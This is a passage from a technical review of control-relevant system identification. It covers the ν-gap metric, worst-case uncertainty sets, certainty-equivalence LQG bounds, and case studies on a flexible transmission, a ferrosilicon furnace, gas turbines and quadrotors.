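A single model with a small closed-loop error gives no guarantee unless the engineer knows how large the error is. *Robust-control-relevant identification* therefore builds a set of models that contains the plant. Among all such sets, it looks for the one with the smallest worst-case J(G,C), which is the largest value over the set's members under the controller used in the experiment.

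Van Herpen, Oomen and Bosgra, in *A Robust-Control-Relevant Perspective on Model Order Selection*, start from the set of all plants that the experimental controller stabilizes. This is already an improvement on adding an error to the transfer function. The plant ran stably in the experiment, so the set has no need to include models that would be unstable under the same controller. One stable transfer function Δ labels each member, with Δ = 0 for the model itself. There is some freedom in how to define Δ, and with a particular choice its size equals the weighted closed-loop error of that member. The set then forms a ball around the model's closed loop, with a radius equal to the distance to the plant's closed loop. The plant lies on the edge of this ball. Its most distant fellow member lies on the opposite edge, two radii away, and so

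worst-case cost ≤ J(G,C) + 2E.

Van Herpen and colleagues apply this to an industrial high-precision positioning device and record the error for models of increasing order.

| Model order | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop error | 2.214 | 0.168 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.105 |

Raising the model order from five to seven reduces the error by a factor of 13, while raising it from eleven to thirteen barely changes it. This gives an engineer a control-related reason to stop at a modest order, which a test of the model's fit to the data would not provide. Around 200 Hz, a nonlinear effect looked different in the validation experiment, so the validation error did not match the error from identification. This mismatch shows a limit of the theory, because a linear model set covers such an effect only as far as the experiments have revealed it.

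The designer must also choose how detailed to make the bound on Δ. A single number for all frequencies is simplest, and van Herpen and colleagues prove that a bound that varies with frequency does not improve this worst-case limit as long as the controller stays the same. This no longer holds for a new controller, because the new loop amplifies errors at different frequencies, and an error that was harmless under the old controller may now determine the worst case. For the positioning device, a frequency-dependent bound captures resonances above 600 Hz that the constant bound leaves almost entirely uncertain, so the new controller can compensate for them.

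### Why a small error may not survive redesign

Every use of the closed-loop error has the same difficulty. Schrama's inequality requires the same controller throughout, but engineers usually fit a model in order to replace the controller, so they measure E with the old controller and need it for the new one. Schrama warns that E can become very large after a redesign, even when the new controller is as robust as the model allows.

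For P1 and P2, the error in the complementary sensitivity grows from 0.05 at a gain of 0.01 to 0.49 at 0.1, 1.02 at 0.2, 2.5 at 0.4 and 44 at 0.8. The last of these gains is just below P2's stability limit. An engineer who validated P1 in closed loop at a gain of 0.01 would have judged it an excellent model, but would have learned very little about a controller with a gain of 1.

Iteration doesn't fully solve this. Ljung points out that in each round the engineer varies the model while holding the controller fixed, and so ignores how changing the model will affect the next controller. The rounds may settle on a model that is best for its own controller, although another model of the same order would have led to a better controller. According to Ljung, the model they settle on is the one that leads to the best controller only if it equals the plant. Gevers adds that the rounds may not settle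 at all, and that raising performance may shrink the margins until the loop fails.

The remedy Gevers describes is to limit each change of controller. Plant and controller play symmetric roles in the ν-gap theorem, so it also applies to the distance between two controllers. If the old controller stabilizes the plant with margin b, any new controller whose ν-gap from the old one is less than b also stabilizes it. For P2 at a gain of 0.2, in the scaled units of the last row of the first table, the margin is 0.34. The theorem therefore guarantees stability if the gain is raised in one step to at most about 0.42, half of what the plant would actually tolerate. However, the engineer has to know the margin on the real plant. One way to find it is to subtract the closed-loop error from the margin on the model. This fails with P1 as the model, because the error of 2.05 is larger than any margin can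 be. The alternative is to estimate the margin from measurements on the running loop.

If the new controller differs from the old one by more than the limit allows, the engineer can make part of the change. Gevers gives a family of controllers that leads from the old one to the new, all of which stabilize the model. The engineer can stop at the last controller for which the closed-loop error guarantees stability on the plant. For standard cost functions, this intermediate controller performs better on the model than the old one did.

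A stability test that uses the present controller can permit larger controller changes than a gap-metric test. *Controller Tuning Freedom under Plant Identification Uncertainty*, by Douma, Van den Hof and Bosgra, describes the difference between plant and model relative to the present controller, as van Herpen and colleagues do, and the change of controller relative to the present model. The new loop is stable if the product of the two sizes is less than 1. In the paper's example, the sizes are 0.968 and 0.764, so the product is about 0.74. The gap-metric distances are 0.917 between plant and model and 0.286 between the controllers. Both exceed the margin of 0.057, so the gap-metric test would not guarantee stability after either change alone.

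Douma and colleagues prove that their test always permits at least as much retuning as the corresponding ν-gap test, which requires the two distances to add up to less than the margin. This result compares the regions around the present controller within which each test guarantees that every change is safe. For a specific new controller, one can compute its margin on the model and apply Vinnicombe's theorem directly, which is less conservative than adding distances.

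### The cost of designing on wrong parameters

Another approach builds the redesign into the measure. Let a list of parameters θ describe the plant, and let θ̂ be the estimate from data. Designing the optimal controller K(θ̂) as if the estimate were correct goes by the name of *certainty equivalence*. If J(K,θ) is now the average running cost of controller K on the plant, the loss from using the estimate is

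J(K(θ̂),θ) − J(K(θ),θ).

Håkan Hjalmarsson's work on experiment design uses the term *application cost* for a loss of this kind. It is zero when θ̂ = θ and never negative, so for a smooth problem its slope is zero there, and for small errors it is approximately

½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the estimate. It shows which parameter errors are expensive.

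In a one-parameter example, the plant is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is random noise with variance 1, and the goal is to minimize the average of x². The best controller, u = −a·x, leaves only the noise, so the average is 1. An engineer who believes the parameter is a + e uses u = −(a + e)·x, which raises the average to 1/(1 − e²). For e = 0.1 the increase is 0.0101, close to the quadratic estimate e² = 0.01. For e = 0.5 the increase is 0.33, but the estimate is 0.25. At e = 1 the variance of x grows without limit, while the estimate is still only 1. The quadratic estimate is therefore accurate only for small e, and a separate argument must show that the controller stabilizes the plant.

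*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that, for linear plants with a cost quadratic in the state and input, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the model error. The result holds whether the controller sees the full state (LQR) or only noisy measurements (LQG). For an earlier method that guarded against model error, the bound on the loss was proportional to the error itself, so ignoring the uncertainty gives the better guarantee when the error is small.

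This advantage holds only for accurate models. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, note that the certainty-equivalence result allows less model error. An optimal LQG controller also has no guaranteed stability margin, so even a small error can make the loop unstable. The paper's controller is instead designed for a bounded error in the model's numerator and denominator factors, a kind of error the ν-gap also describes. The guaranteed loss then falls only about as fast as one over the square root of the experiment's length.

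Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, quantify how much data the LQG problem needs. Let F be the Fisher information of one experiment, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. With N independent experiments and N large enough, no learning method can guarantee an average loss below

¼ · trace(H·F⁻¹) / N

for all plants near the given one. Certainty equivalence approaches the same expression with ½ in place of ¼, so no other method can improve on it by more than a factor of two in the long run.

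Their hardest example adapts a classic LQG problem in which the optimal controller has almost no stability margin. The only unknown is the strength of the input. A parameter σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ shrinks, H grows like 2048·σ^(−3/2). Reducing σ by a factor of 100 multiplies H by 1000, so the estimate must be about 32 times as accurate to keep the same loss. The problem gets harder despite the lower measurement noise because the optimal design moves towards a loop that is extremely sensitive to the unknown input strength.

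The expression H·F⁻¹ also guides experiment design, because the data should be most informative about the parameters to which the cost is most sensitive. Hjalmarsson's approach starts from the largest loss the user will accept. The estimates that keep the loss within this limit fill an ellipsoid whose shape depends on H, and the experiment must be informative enough for the likely estimates to fall inside it.

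Suppose two parameters have entries 100 and 1 in H, and the engineer can divide a fixed amount of information between them. An equal split gives a trace of 202. The best split puts ten elevenths into the first parameter and gives 121, so the equal split needs about 67 percent more data for the same loss. H and F depend on the unknown plant, so the experiment has to adapt as estimates improve. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives an algorithm that does this for a broad class of tasks, including LQR, and proves that it needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible method.

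All these results assume that some value of θ describes the plant exactly. They do not cover a model whose structure is too simple, such as P1 used to model P2, where more data will not remove the error.

Small parameter errors have little effect on the average cost because the controller minimizes that cost, so its slope is zero at the minimum. The same isn't true of a constraint. In the one-parameter example, suppose the state is 5 and the engineer steers it to a limit of 10 by choosing u = 10 − â·5, where â is the estimate of a. If a is 0.1 larger than the estimate, the next state will be 10.5 on average. Halving the parameter error divides the increase in average cost by four but only halves the average amount by which the state exceeds its limit.

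## The flexible transmission study: distance from a model to a whole uncertainty set

The ν-gap and the closed-loop error both compare a model with the plant, but an engineer never knows the plant's exact transfer function. An experiment gives an estimate and some measure of how far off it may be. Gevers and colleagues collect all the plants that remain plausible after the experiment into an *uncertainty set* and measure the distance from the design model to the farthest plant in it.

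### From data to an uncertainty set

Recorded data come in samples, so the models here are in discrete time. The symbol z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one sample, and the frequency response is G evaluated at z = e^(iω), with ω between 0 and π radians per sample. A model has the form

G(z) = (b₁z⁻¹ + … + bₘz⁻ᵐ) / (1 + a₁z⁻¹ + … + aₙz⁻ⁿ).

Let θ be the list of its coefficients. Prediction error identification returns an estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix P, which describes how much the estimate would scatter if one repeated the experiment with fresh noise. Gevers and colleagues use a *full-order* model, which has enough coefficients for some value of θ to reproduce the plant exactly. The only remaining error then comes from noise. With enough data, the true θ lies with 95 percent probability inside the ellipsoid

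(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < χ,

where χ depends only on the number of coefficients (5.99 for two, 12.6 for six). The uncertainty set D consists of all transfer functions whose coefficients lie in this ellipsoid.

Standard robust control tools are built for simpler sets, such as a model plus any error below a given bound at each frequency. Enclosing D in such a set would include plants that the experiment had made implausible, so Gevers and colleagues developed tools that work on D itself.

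The size and shape of D depend on the experiment. At each frequency, the variance of the estimated response is roughly proportional to the noise power divided by the product of the input power and the number of samples. An engineer can therefore shrink D at the frequencies that matter by putting more input power there.

### The worst-case ν-gap and its guarantee

The *worst-case chordal distance* κWC(ω) is the largest chordal distance at frequency ω between the design model and any plant in D. The *worst-case ν-gap* δWC is the largest ν-gap between the model and any plant in D. If the winding-number condition holds for at least one plant in D, δWC equals the maximum of κWC over all frequencies. The condition always holds for at least one plant when the design model belongs to D.

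Finding κWC requires a search over all the coefficients at once, which convex optimization can do without the risk of stopping at a local optimum. Multiplying out the denominators turns the condition κ² ≤ γ into a quadratic inequality in θ, and another quadratic inequality defines the ellipsoid. Requiring the first to hold for every θ in the ellipsoid is equivalent to a matrix inequality with one extra unknown. κWC is the square root of the smallest γ that satisfies this matrix inequality. The engineer repeats the calculation over a grid of frequencies, which has to be fine for lightly damped plants because a narrow resonance peak could otherwise fall between two grid points.

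By Vinnicombe's theorem, any controller whose margin on the model exceeds δWC stabilizes every plant in D. It therefore stabilizes the real plant with at least 95 percent probability.

Before designing a controller, an engineer can therefore test the model by comparing δWC with the best margin that any controller can reach on it. The guarantee covers controllers whose margin lies between these two numbers. If δWC is well below the best margin, the engineer has a wide choice of such controllers. If it isn't, Gevers and colleagues recommend a new experiment. The same test applies to a simpler design model, whose worst-case ν-gap is at most that of the full-order estimate plus the ν-gap between the two models.

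Once a controller is available, the less demanding frequency-by-frequency test also applies, with κWC in place of the chordal distance. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues give a simulated example where this matters in *The Role of Experimental Conditions in Model Validation for Control*. The true ν-gap between model and plant is 0.0163. Because of the uncertainty remaining after 1000 samples, the worst-case ν-gap is 0.2604 for an open-loop experiment and 0.0572 for a closed-loop one, about 16 and 3.5 times the true gap. A constant gain of 1.5 has a margin of only 0.0461 on the model, which is smaller than both worst-case gaps, so it fails the single-number test for both sets. The frequency-by-frequency test guarantees stability for the closed-loop set but not for the open-loop one.

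Both of these tests can reject a controller that stabilizes all of D. Gevers and colleagues also give an exact test. For a fixed controller and frequency, the instability condition 1 + GC = 0 is a linear equation in θ, so one can calculate the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to the nearest solution, in units of the ellipsoid's radius. The *stability radius* is the inverse of this distance. The controller stabilizes every plant in D exactly when it stabilizes the central model and the stability radius is at most 1 at all frequencies. A similar convex program gives the worst value over D of a performance measure such as the sensitivity. Gevers and colleagues call these checks *controller validation*.

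### Two experiments on the transmission

In a companion paper of the same title, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002) apply the method to a simulated flexible transmission, a well-known benchmark for robust control. The plant has four poles and a delay, and the sampling interval is 0.05 seconds. Direct calculation from its coefficients gives two lightly damped resonances, near 1.25 and 4.7 hertz. The controller must keep the loop stable and the peak of the sensitivity function below 6 decibels, so feedback may amplify a disturbance by a factor of at most 2 at any frequency.

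The study compares two experiments, each 256 samples (about 13 seconds) long. In the open-loop experiment, the input switches between two levels in a random-looking pattern while occasional random steps disturb the output. In the closed-loop experiment, an existing controller runs the plant and a similar switching signal enters at the plant's input. Gevers and colleagues set the strength of this signal so that the total output variance is the same in both experiments, because industrial users usually care most about that variance. From each experiment they estimate a model with six coefficients and its 95 percent uncertainty set. Both sets contain the true coefficients.

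| | Open-loop experiment | Closed-loop experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Output variance | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio at the output | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| Worst-case ν-gap | 0.2214 | 0.1097 |
| Best margin achievable on the model | 0.4685 | 0.4650 |
| Stability radius with the test controller | 0.3244 | 0.2375 |
| Worst-case sensitivity peak with the test controller | 5.97 dB | 5.00 dB |

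The two estimated models are similar, so their best margins are almost the same, but the uncertainty sets around them differ much more. The worst-case ν-gap is 47 percent of the best margin after the open-loop experiment and 24 percent after the closed-loop one, so Gevers and colleagues prefer the model and set from the closed-loop experiment for design.

For the last two rows, they take a controller that other researchers had designed for the benchmark. It meets the specifications on both estimated models, and the stability radii show that it also stabilizes every plant in either set. The open-loop ellipsoid could grow about threefold in every direction before it included a plant that this controller fails to stabilize, and the closed-loop ellipsoid about fourfold. The sensitivity reaches 5.97 decibels for the worst plant in the open-loop set, just under the limit, so a slightly less favourable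 noise record could have led the engineer to reject a good controller. For the worst plant in the closed-loop set, the sensitivity stays a full decibel below the limit.

The two experiments had equal output variance, but disturbances accounted for more than half of it in open loop and about a fifth in closed loop. Feedback suppressed part of the disturbance, which allowed a much stronger input within the same output variance. The input variance rose by a factor of 6.5, and the variances of the two numerator coefficients fell by slightly more than a factor of six, so much of the improvement probably comes from driving the plant harder. This is an advantage when the experiment is limited by how much the product may vary, but the comparison doesn't show that closed-loop data are better when the actuator is the limit.

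### A furnace whose gain may have the wrong sign

The second case in Gevers and colleagues is the production of ferrosilicon, an alloy that should contain about 76 percent silicon by weight. The operator adjusts the amount of iron oxide in the raw materials once a day. An earlier study of a real furnace had given the model

y(t) = 0.44·y(t − 1) − 0.0028·u(t − 1) + 46.1 + noise,

where y is the percentage of silicon and u is the iron oxide in kilograms. Gevers and colleagues keep this as the design model. Since they have no access to the furnace, they draw a "true" plant at random from within two standard deviations of the model, which gives coefficients of 0.34 and −0.0032. They then simulate 300 daily samples in open loop and 300 in closed loop, with a stated input variance of 20 in both cases.

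The worst-case ν-gaps are 0.0225 for the open-loop set and 0.0156 for the closed-loop set, and the best achievable margin is 0.99. Gevers and colleagues infer that both sets are well suited to robust design. Their controller, however, has a margin of only 0.0169 on the model. By the single-number test, it is safe for the closed-loop set but not for the open-loop one. The exact test gives stability radii of 0.657 in open loop and 0.211 in closed loop, so the controller in fact stabilizes both sets. (The published closed-loop estimates give at least 0.45 instead of 0.211, which leads to the same conclusion.)

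The performance check, however, requires the controller to reduce slow variations in the silicon content and keep its sensitivity peak below 1 decibel. The controller passes this check for the closed-loop set but fails it for the open-loop set. Gevers and colleagues explain that the worst-case ν-gap indicates robust stability but not robust performance.

Calculated directly from the published estimates, the design model's static gain (its value at zero frequency) is −0.005, and the static gains in the open-loop set range from −0.028 to +0.0035. So after 300 days of data, the engineer still can't be sure whether more iron oxide lowers or raises the silicon content. If the gain is positive, the controller pushes in the wrong direction and amplifies slow noise by up to about 3 decibels. The loop remains stable only because this controller acts gently. In the closed-loop set, all static gains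 are negative, but they range from −0.021 to −0.0009.

The choice of units makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is in the ratio of 0.0225 to 0.99. One kilogram of iron oxide changes the silicon content very little, so all the plants lie close together near the bottom of the sphere. If we multiply the plant by 84 and divide the controller by 84, so that the controller's static gain is 1, the worst-case ν-gaps rise to roughly 0.7 and 0.6, and the controller's margin rises to about 0.91. The single-number test now guarantees stability for both sets, and the distances also reflect how poorly the data determine the plant.

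The furnace example is also weaker evidence for closed-loop experiments than it appears. With 300 samples, an input variance of 20 and a noise variance of 0.078, the variance of the estimated input coefficient can't be much below 0.078/(300 × 20), or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The reported value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in open loop but only 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ in closed loop. This suggests that the variance of the closed-loop input was about twice the stated value. As in the transmission example, the study uses one noise record per experiment.

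### Designing the input to shrink the gap

If the worst-case ν-gap measures how useful an experiment is for control, one can choose the experiment that minimizes it. Hildebrand and Gevers (2003), in *Identification for control*, do this for open-loop experiments on stable plants with limited input energy. They optimize the input's power spectrum, which describes how its energy is spread over frequency. The problem is quasiconvex, so standard algorithms can find the global optimum, and a sum of a few sinusoids can produce the best spectrum.

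The best input depends on the unknown plant and noise level, so Hildebrand and Gevers estimate both with a preliminary experiment. They test the approach in 500 simulated runs on a second-order plant, with 1000 samples per experiment. Each run starts with a white-noise input, which spreads its power evenly over frequency, then uses separate experiments with inputs that optimize different criteria.

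| Input | Mean worst-case ν-gap |
|---|---|
| White noise | 0.1345 |
| Smallest ellipsoid volume (D-optimal) | 0.1434 |
| Shortest longest axis of the ellipsoid (E-optimal) | 0.1055 |
| Smallest worst-case ν-gap | 0.0937 |
| Smallest approximate worst-case ν-gap | 0.0927 |

The D-optimal input, a standard choice in statistics, does worse than white noise here. It makes the ellipsoid's volume small, but the worst-case ν-gap depends on which directions in coefficient space remain uncertain. The last row uses an approximation to the exact criterion that is accurate for small ellipsoids. It slightly outperforms the exact criterion because it is less sensitive to errors in the preliminary estimate. Since it is also easier to compute, Hildebrand and Gevers recommend it.

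For small ellipsoids, the worst-case ν-gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so white noise would need about 2100 samples to reach the 0.093 that the optimized experiment reaches with 1000. But the optimized experiment also needs the preliminary one, and if that takes another 1000 samples, most of the saving disappears. Optimizing the experiment helps mainly when the engineer combines both records in the final estimate or already has an adequate earlier model.

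### Fitting the model in the ν-gap itself

Hildebrand and Gevers change the experiment but still fit the model by its prediction errors. Paresh Date and Glenn Vinnicombe fit it by chordal distance instead. Their algorithm, published in *Algorithms for worst case identification in H∞ and in the ν-gap metric* (2004), takes measurements of the plant's frequency response and searches for the model whose largest chordal distance from them, across frequencies, is smallest.

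Date and Lanzon outline the steps for a plant with one input and one output in *An Algorithm for Joint Identification and Control*. They write each measured value of the plant as a ratio N/M, scaled so that |N|² + |M|² = 1. The model is a ratio of two polynomials, f₁/f₂. Multiplying f₁ and f₂ by the same complex number Q leaves the ratio unchanged, so at each frequency the algorithm can choose the Q that brings (Qf₁, Qf₂) closest to (N, M). The remaining distance is the chordal distance. Finding the best polynomials for fixed Q values is a convex problem, and a simple formula gives the best Q once the polynomials are fixed. The algorithm alternates between these two steps, and the fit never gets worse.

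Date (2000) acknowledges in *Identification for Control* that the fit may still stop short of the best model because the problem as a whole isn't convex. The fit also leaves out the winding-number condition. If the resulting model fails that condition, a separate procedure corrects it using any controller known to stabilize the plant. No correction is needed if the plant and model are both stable, or if one controller stabilizes both.

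Date and Lanzon extend the method by adjusting the loop-shaping weights together with the model. In their example, they fit a ninth-order model to noise-free data at 50 frequencies from a simulated unstable plant with two inputs and two outputs. A further fit reduces the largest chordal distance at those frequencies from 0.0550 to 0.0296. The actual ν-gap is slightly larger, at 0.0334, because the worst frequency lies between the measured ones. The best controller for the model has a margin of 0.298 on the model and 0.276 on the weighted plant, so the margin falls by less than the ν-gap allows.

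This method gives a good model for design, but it doesn't by itself give a set that contains the plant with a stated probability. With noisy data, the guarantee weakens by the chordal distance between the true and measured responses, which the engineer must bound separately. In related work, Date and Cantoni (2004) estimate the chordal distance between a given model and a plant that is consistent with noisy closed-loop data and prior assumptions.

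### What if the model structure is too simple?

The 95 percent guarantee depends on the full-order assumption. If an engineer fitted a first-order model to data from P2, the plant with two extra lags, using an input with most of its power at low frequencies, the estimate would settle near P1. As data accumulated, the ellipsoid would shrink around that estimate and the worst-case ν-gap would approach zero. The real plant would remain outside the set, at a distance of about 0.89, so the guarantee would not cover it.

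Neither simulation tests this danger, because in both the estimated model has the same structure as the plant. The simulations show that the calculations work and that different experiments can lead to different decisions about the same controller, but not how often the sets would contain a real transmission or furnace, whose behaviour may be nonlinear or change over time.

*Model Validation for Robust Control and Controller Validation in a Prediction Error Framework* (Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, 2000) describes two ways to work with simple models. One is to keep a low-order design model and identify a separate, richer model of its error. The theory then applies unchanged, but it assumes that the error model, rather than the design model, is rich enough. The other, *stochastic embedding*, treats the missing dynamics as random and estimates their typical size from the data. Gevers and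 colleagues note that this requires models that are linear in their coefficients, which in practice means choosing the denominator in advance.

The theory also covers only plants with one input and one output. Its worst-case performance calculation requires the matrix of four closed-loop responses to have rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other. This generally fails for plants with more inputs and outputs, and Gevers and colleagues warn that extending many of their results is far from trivial. An engineer who can't justify a model order can instead estimate the ν-gap from experiments without fitting a parametric model.

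## The gas turbine study: measuring the ν-gap without a model of the plant

The worst-case ν-gap depends on a model order that the engineer may be unable to justify. Guerrero and colleagues avoid choosing an order by estimating the ν-gap from experiments, without fitting a parametric model. After each experiment, they redesign the input to concentrate on the frequency where the two plants differ most. They try the method on simulated gas turbines.

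### An input that searches for the worst frequency

Let G1 be the design model and G2 the plant. In each round, the engineer applies the same input to both and computes the Fourier transforms of the input, U, and of the two outputs, Y1 and Y2. The ratios Y1/U and Y2/U are the frequency responses of G1 and G2, so U, Y1 and Y2 are enough to calculate the chordal distance κ at each frequency. The engineer then multiplies the magnitude of each frequency component of the input by κ and shifts its phase by the angle of G2 − G1. Finally, the engineer applies an inverse transform to get a new input sequence, rescales it to a fixed energy, and uses it in the next round.

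This method adapts power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) notes that engineers already use power iterations to estimate the H∞ norm of a modelling error from experiments. If the chordal distance at some frequency is five percent below the maximum, sixty rounds reduce the energy at that frequency, relative to the energy at the worst frequency, to 0.2 percent of its initial value. If the distance is only one percent below the maximum, about 30 percent remains, but this has little effect on the estimate because the distance there is so close to the maximum.

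The estimate of the ν-gap is the factor by which the last round changed the size of the input before rescaling. Without noise, this is a root-mean-square average of κ over the frequencies in the input, weighted by their energy. It rises towards the largest chordal distance and never exceeds it. Stopping early therefore underestimates the ν-gap, which is the more dangerous error because a controller whose margin lies between the estimate and the true ν-gap would seem to have a guarantee. The worst-case ν-gap of an uncertainty set is usually an overestimate.

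The winding-number condition needs information from all frequencies, so Guerrero and colleagues test it with data from the first ten rounds, while the input is still broad. They average the measured responses, compute the curves of f₁ and f₂, and add up the changes in phase along each curve to count how often it goes round the origin. If the counts differ, or if either curve passes too close to the origin, the procedure stops and returns a ν-gap of 1. The narrowing of the input during these ten rounds matters less than one might expect. At every frequency

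κ² + |f₂|² / ((1 + |G1|²)(1 + |G2|²)) = 1,

so f₂ can approach the origin only where κ approaches 1, and the procedure keeps putting energy at such frequencies.

The test can give the wrong answer when one of the plants is unstable. The number of turns around the origin equals the number of zeros minus the number of poles in the right half-plane, but the condition concerns only the zeros. This makes no difference for two stable plants, and all of the paper's examples are stable. For P1 and P3, however, f₁ has one zero and one pole in the right half-plane, while f₂ has one zero and two poles. Comparing turns would therefore reject this pair, which satisfies the condition, and would accept the low-gain pair 0.01/(s + 1) and 0.01/(s − 1), which does not. Since nobody would run these open-loop experiments on an unstable plant, the engineer would have to measure its response under a stabilizing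 controller and would also need to know how many unstable poles it has.

### What 0.2172 and 0.3323 would permit

The turbine models describe how the position of the gas control valve affects the generated power. Each consists of a gain, two first-order lags and a short combustion delay. In the first case, the "true" plant has parameters that other researchers estimated for a 172-megawatt unit, and the design model comes from data on a 162-megawatt unit, so the simulation compares models of two different machines.

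Each experiment has 9,000 samples at intervals of 0.05 seconds, with measurement noise of variance 0.01 on both outputs. Guerrero and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh noise. The average estimate settles near 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. This is the value MATLAB computes from the known transfer functions. The worst frequency is about 2.7 radians per second, where the design model has a gain of 0.54.

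The second case compares two General Electric turbines, the 294-megawatt Frame 9F and the 88-megawatt Frame 6F, and treats both as unknown. The average settles near 0.3323 after about 100 rounds, again matching MATLAB. The worst frequency is much lower than in the first case, about 0.25 radians per second.

By Vinnicombe's theorem, any controller with a margin above 0.2172 on the design model would stabilize the plant in the first case. In the second, a controller would need a margin above 0.3323 on the 9F to be sure of stabilizing the 6F. MathWorks' documentation for MATLAB's *ncfmargin* function gives 0.3 as the level above which robustness is generally good. A controller with exactly this margin would stabilize the plant in the first case, with a margin of at least 0.086 by the arcsine bound, but would have no guarantee in the second. A margin of 0.5 on the 9F would guarantee at least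 0.18 on the 6F.

Guerrero and colleagues did not specify a controller or measure a margin, so neither guarantee applies yet. They suggest estimating the margin with another power iteration, and say that a controller tuned for the 9F may also suit the 6F. Reusing the controller is meant to keep nitrogen oxide emissions within limits without sending a specialist to spend one to three days tuning the second turbine. The ν-gap is of limited help here because the models' output is power, and a controller could keep power stable on both machines while the 6F exceeded its emission limit.

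### A pair that fails the winding-number condition

The third example is small enough to check by hand. The plants are

G1(z) = (1 − z⁻¹)/(1 − 0.8z⁻¹) and G2(z) = 1.8·z⁻¹·G1(z),

so G2 has 1.8 times the gain of G1 and an extra delay of one sample. At the highest frequency a sampled signal can represent, z = −1. There G1 = 2/1.8 = 1.111 and G2 = −2, which gives

κ = 3.111 / (√2.235 · √5) = 0.9308.

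This is the largest chordal distance between the two plants. The winding number check uses two curves. The first, f₁ = 1 + |G1|², is always positive and cannot go round the origin. The second, f₂ = 1 + 1.8·e^(−iω)·|G1|², equals 1 at zero frequency, where G1 is zero. As ω increases, f₂ passes below the origin and reaches −1.22 at the highest frequency. The negative frequencies supply the mirror image above the origin, so f₂ makes one full turn. The pair fails the winding number condition, so its ν-gap is 1.

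In the simulation, the estimate approaches 0.9308 until the test detects the failure after ten rounds and stops the procedure. This is the correct outcome, but the paper also calls 0.9308 MATLAB's value of the ν-gap, which contradicts the definition it uses. The confusion doesn't change whether the theorem gives a guarantee, because the best margin that any controller achieves on G1 is 0.914, by direct calculation, and even a ν-gap of 0.9308 would be too large. The controller that achieves this margin, a constant gain of 0.445, stabilizes G2 even without a guarantee, since G2's loop becomes unstable only at a gain of 0.5.

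### From simulation to a real turbine

The simulated turbines are linear, never drift and start every experiment at rest. Guerrero and colleagues describe the intended tests as short, but one run of 9,000 samples takes seven and a half minutes. Not counting the time to settle between runs, 60 rounds take seven and a half hours and 100 rounds take twelve and a half. In the second case, both turbines would have to be tested for that long. Over so many hours, the weather and the load could change the plant, and the method would then mix data from before and after the change.

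The analysis assumes no noise. With noise, the estimate can be above or below the true ν-gap, and the paper gives no confidence interval. The average of 100 simulated repetitions is close to the true value, but an engineer would have only one repetition and would need to know how large its error might be. If the controller's margin were 0.25, an underestimate of 0.033 in the first turbine case would invalidate the guarantee.

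The effect of the noise also depends on the strength of the input. As written, the algorithm scales each input to a total energy of 1, which is a root-mean-square level of about 0.01 over 9,000 samples. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about ten times that level, and would swamp the early, broad inputs that the winding-number test relies on, so the simulations presumably used a stronger signal.

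The last experiments also raise a safety concern, because they apply a nearly pure sinusoid at the frequency where the plant and the model differ most, and the model is least able to predict the plant's response there. For a lightly damped plant, this frequency may be close to a resonance. Limiting the size of the input is then not enough, and the test should also stop if the output leaves its permitted range. For the turbines, the grid operator would set this range, and it allows only small variations in power during a test.

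Finally, the method covers plants with one input and one output, and Guerrero and colleagues leave the extension to more for future work.

### Other routes from data to a gap

Guerrero and colleagues know of no earlier data-driven method for estimating the ν-gap, but part of the idea is older. In *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*, Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020) estimated the largest chordal distance between real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. They flew each quadrotor along a sinusoidal path at a chosen frequency, calculated the chordal distance from the recorded responses, and used a statistical model to choose the next frequency. The estimates settled after nine frequencies.

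The aim was to choose which of five quadrotors, two of them simulated, should supply a learned model to improve the path tracking of a sixth. The table compares the estimated distances with the average reduction in tracking error over 15 test flights.

| Source quadrotor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance from the target | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Reduction in tracking error | 67.2% | 66.2% | 57.9% | 52.1% | 12.3% |

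The distance ranks the five sources correctly, but it doesn't predict how much each one helps. It grows by only 0.04 between the last two quadrotors, yet most of the improvement disappears. Sorocky and colleagues searched a limited band of frequencies and did not test the winding number, so their distance can't be used to guarantee stability. They also acknowledge that they have no threshold below which a transfer is sure to help.

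Koenings, Krueger and colleagues had published a data-driven method for the older gap metric in 2017. Since the ν-gap never exceeds the gap, a controller whose margin is larger than the gap has the same guarantee, though fewer controllers qualify. Their method also computes the best achievable margin from data, so the turbine engineer could check whether any controller could qualify. Sorocky and colleagues object that the method needs large amounts of data.

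A single recording from each plant can be enough if one compares behaviour over a fixed number of samples L. In *Behavioral uncertainty quantification for data-driven control*, Padoan, Coulson and colleagues (2022) form a matrix whose columns are all the stretches of L consecutive samples in a recording. If the input varied enough and there was no noise, linear combinations of these columns give every trajectory of length L that the linear plant can produce. The *L-gap* is the gap between the two plants' sets of length-L trajectories, and a standard matrix decomposition computes it without further experiments.

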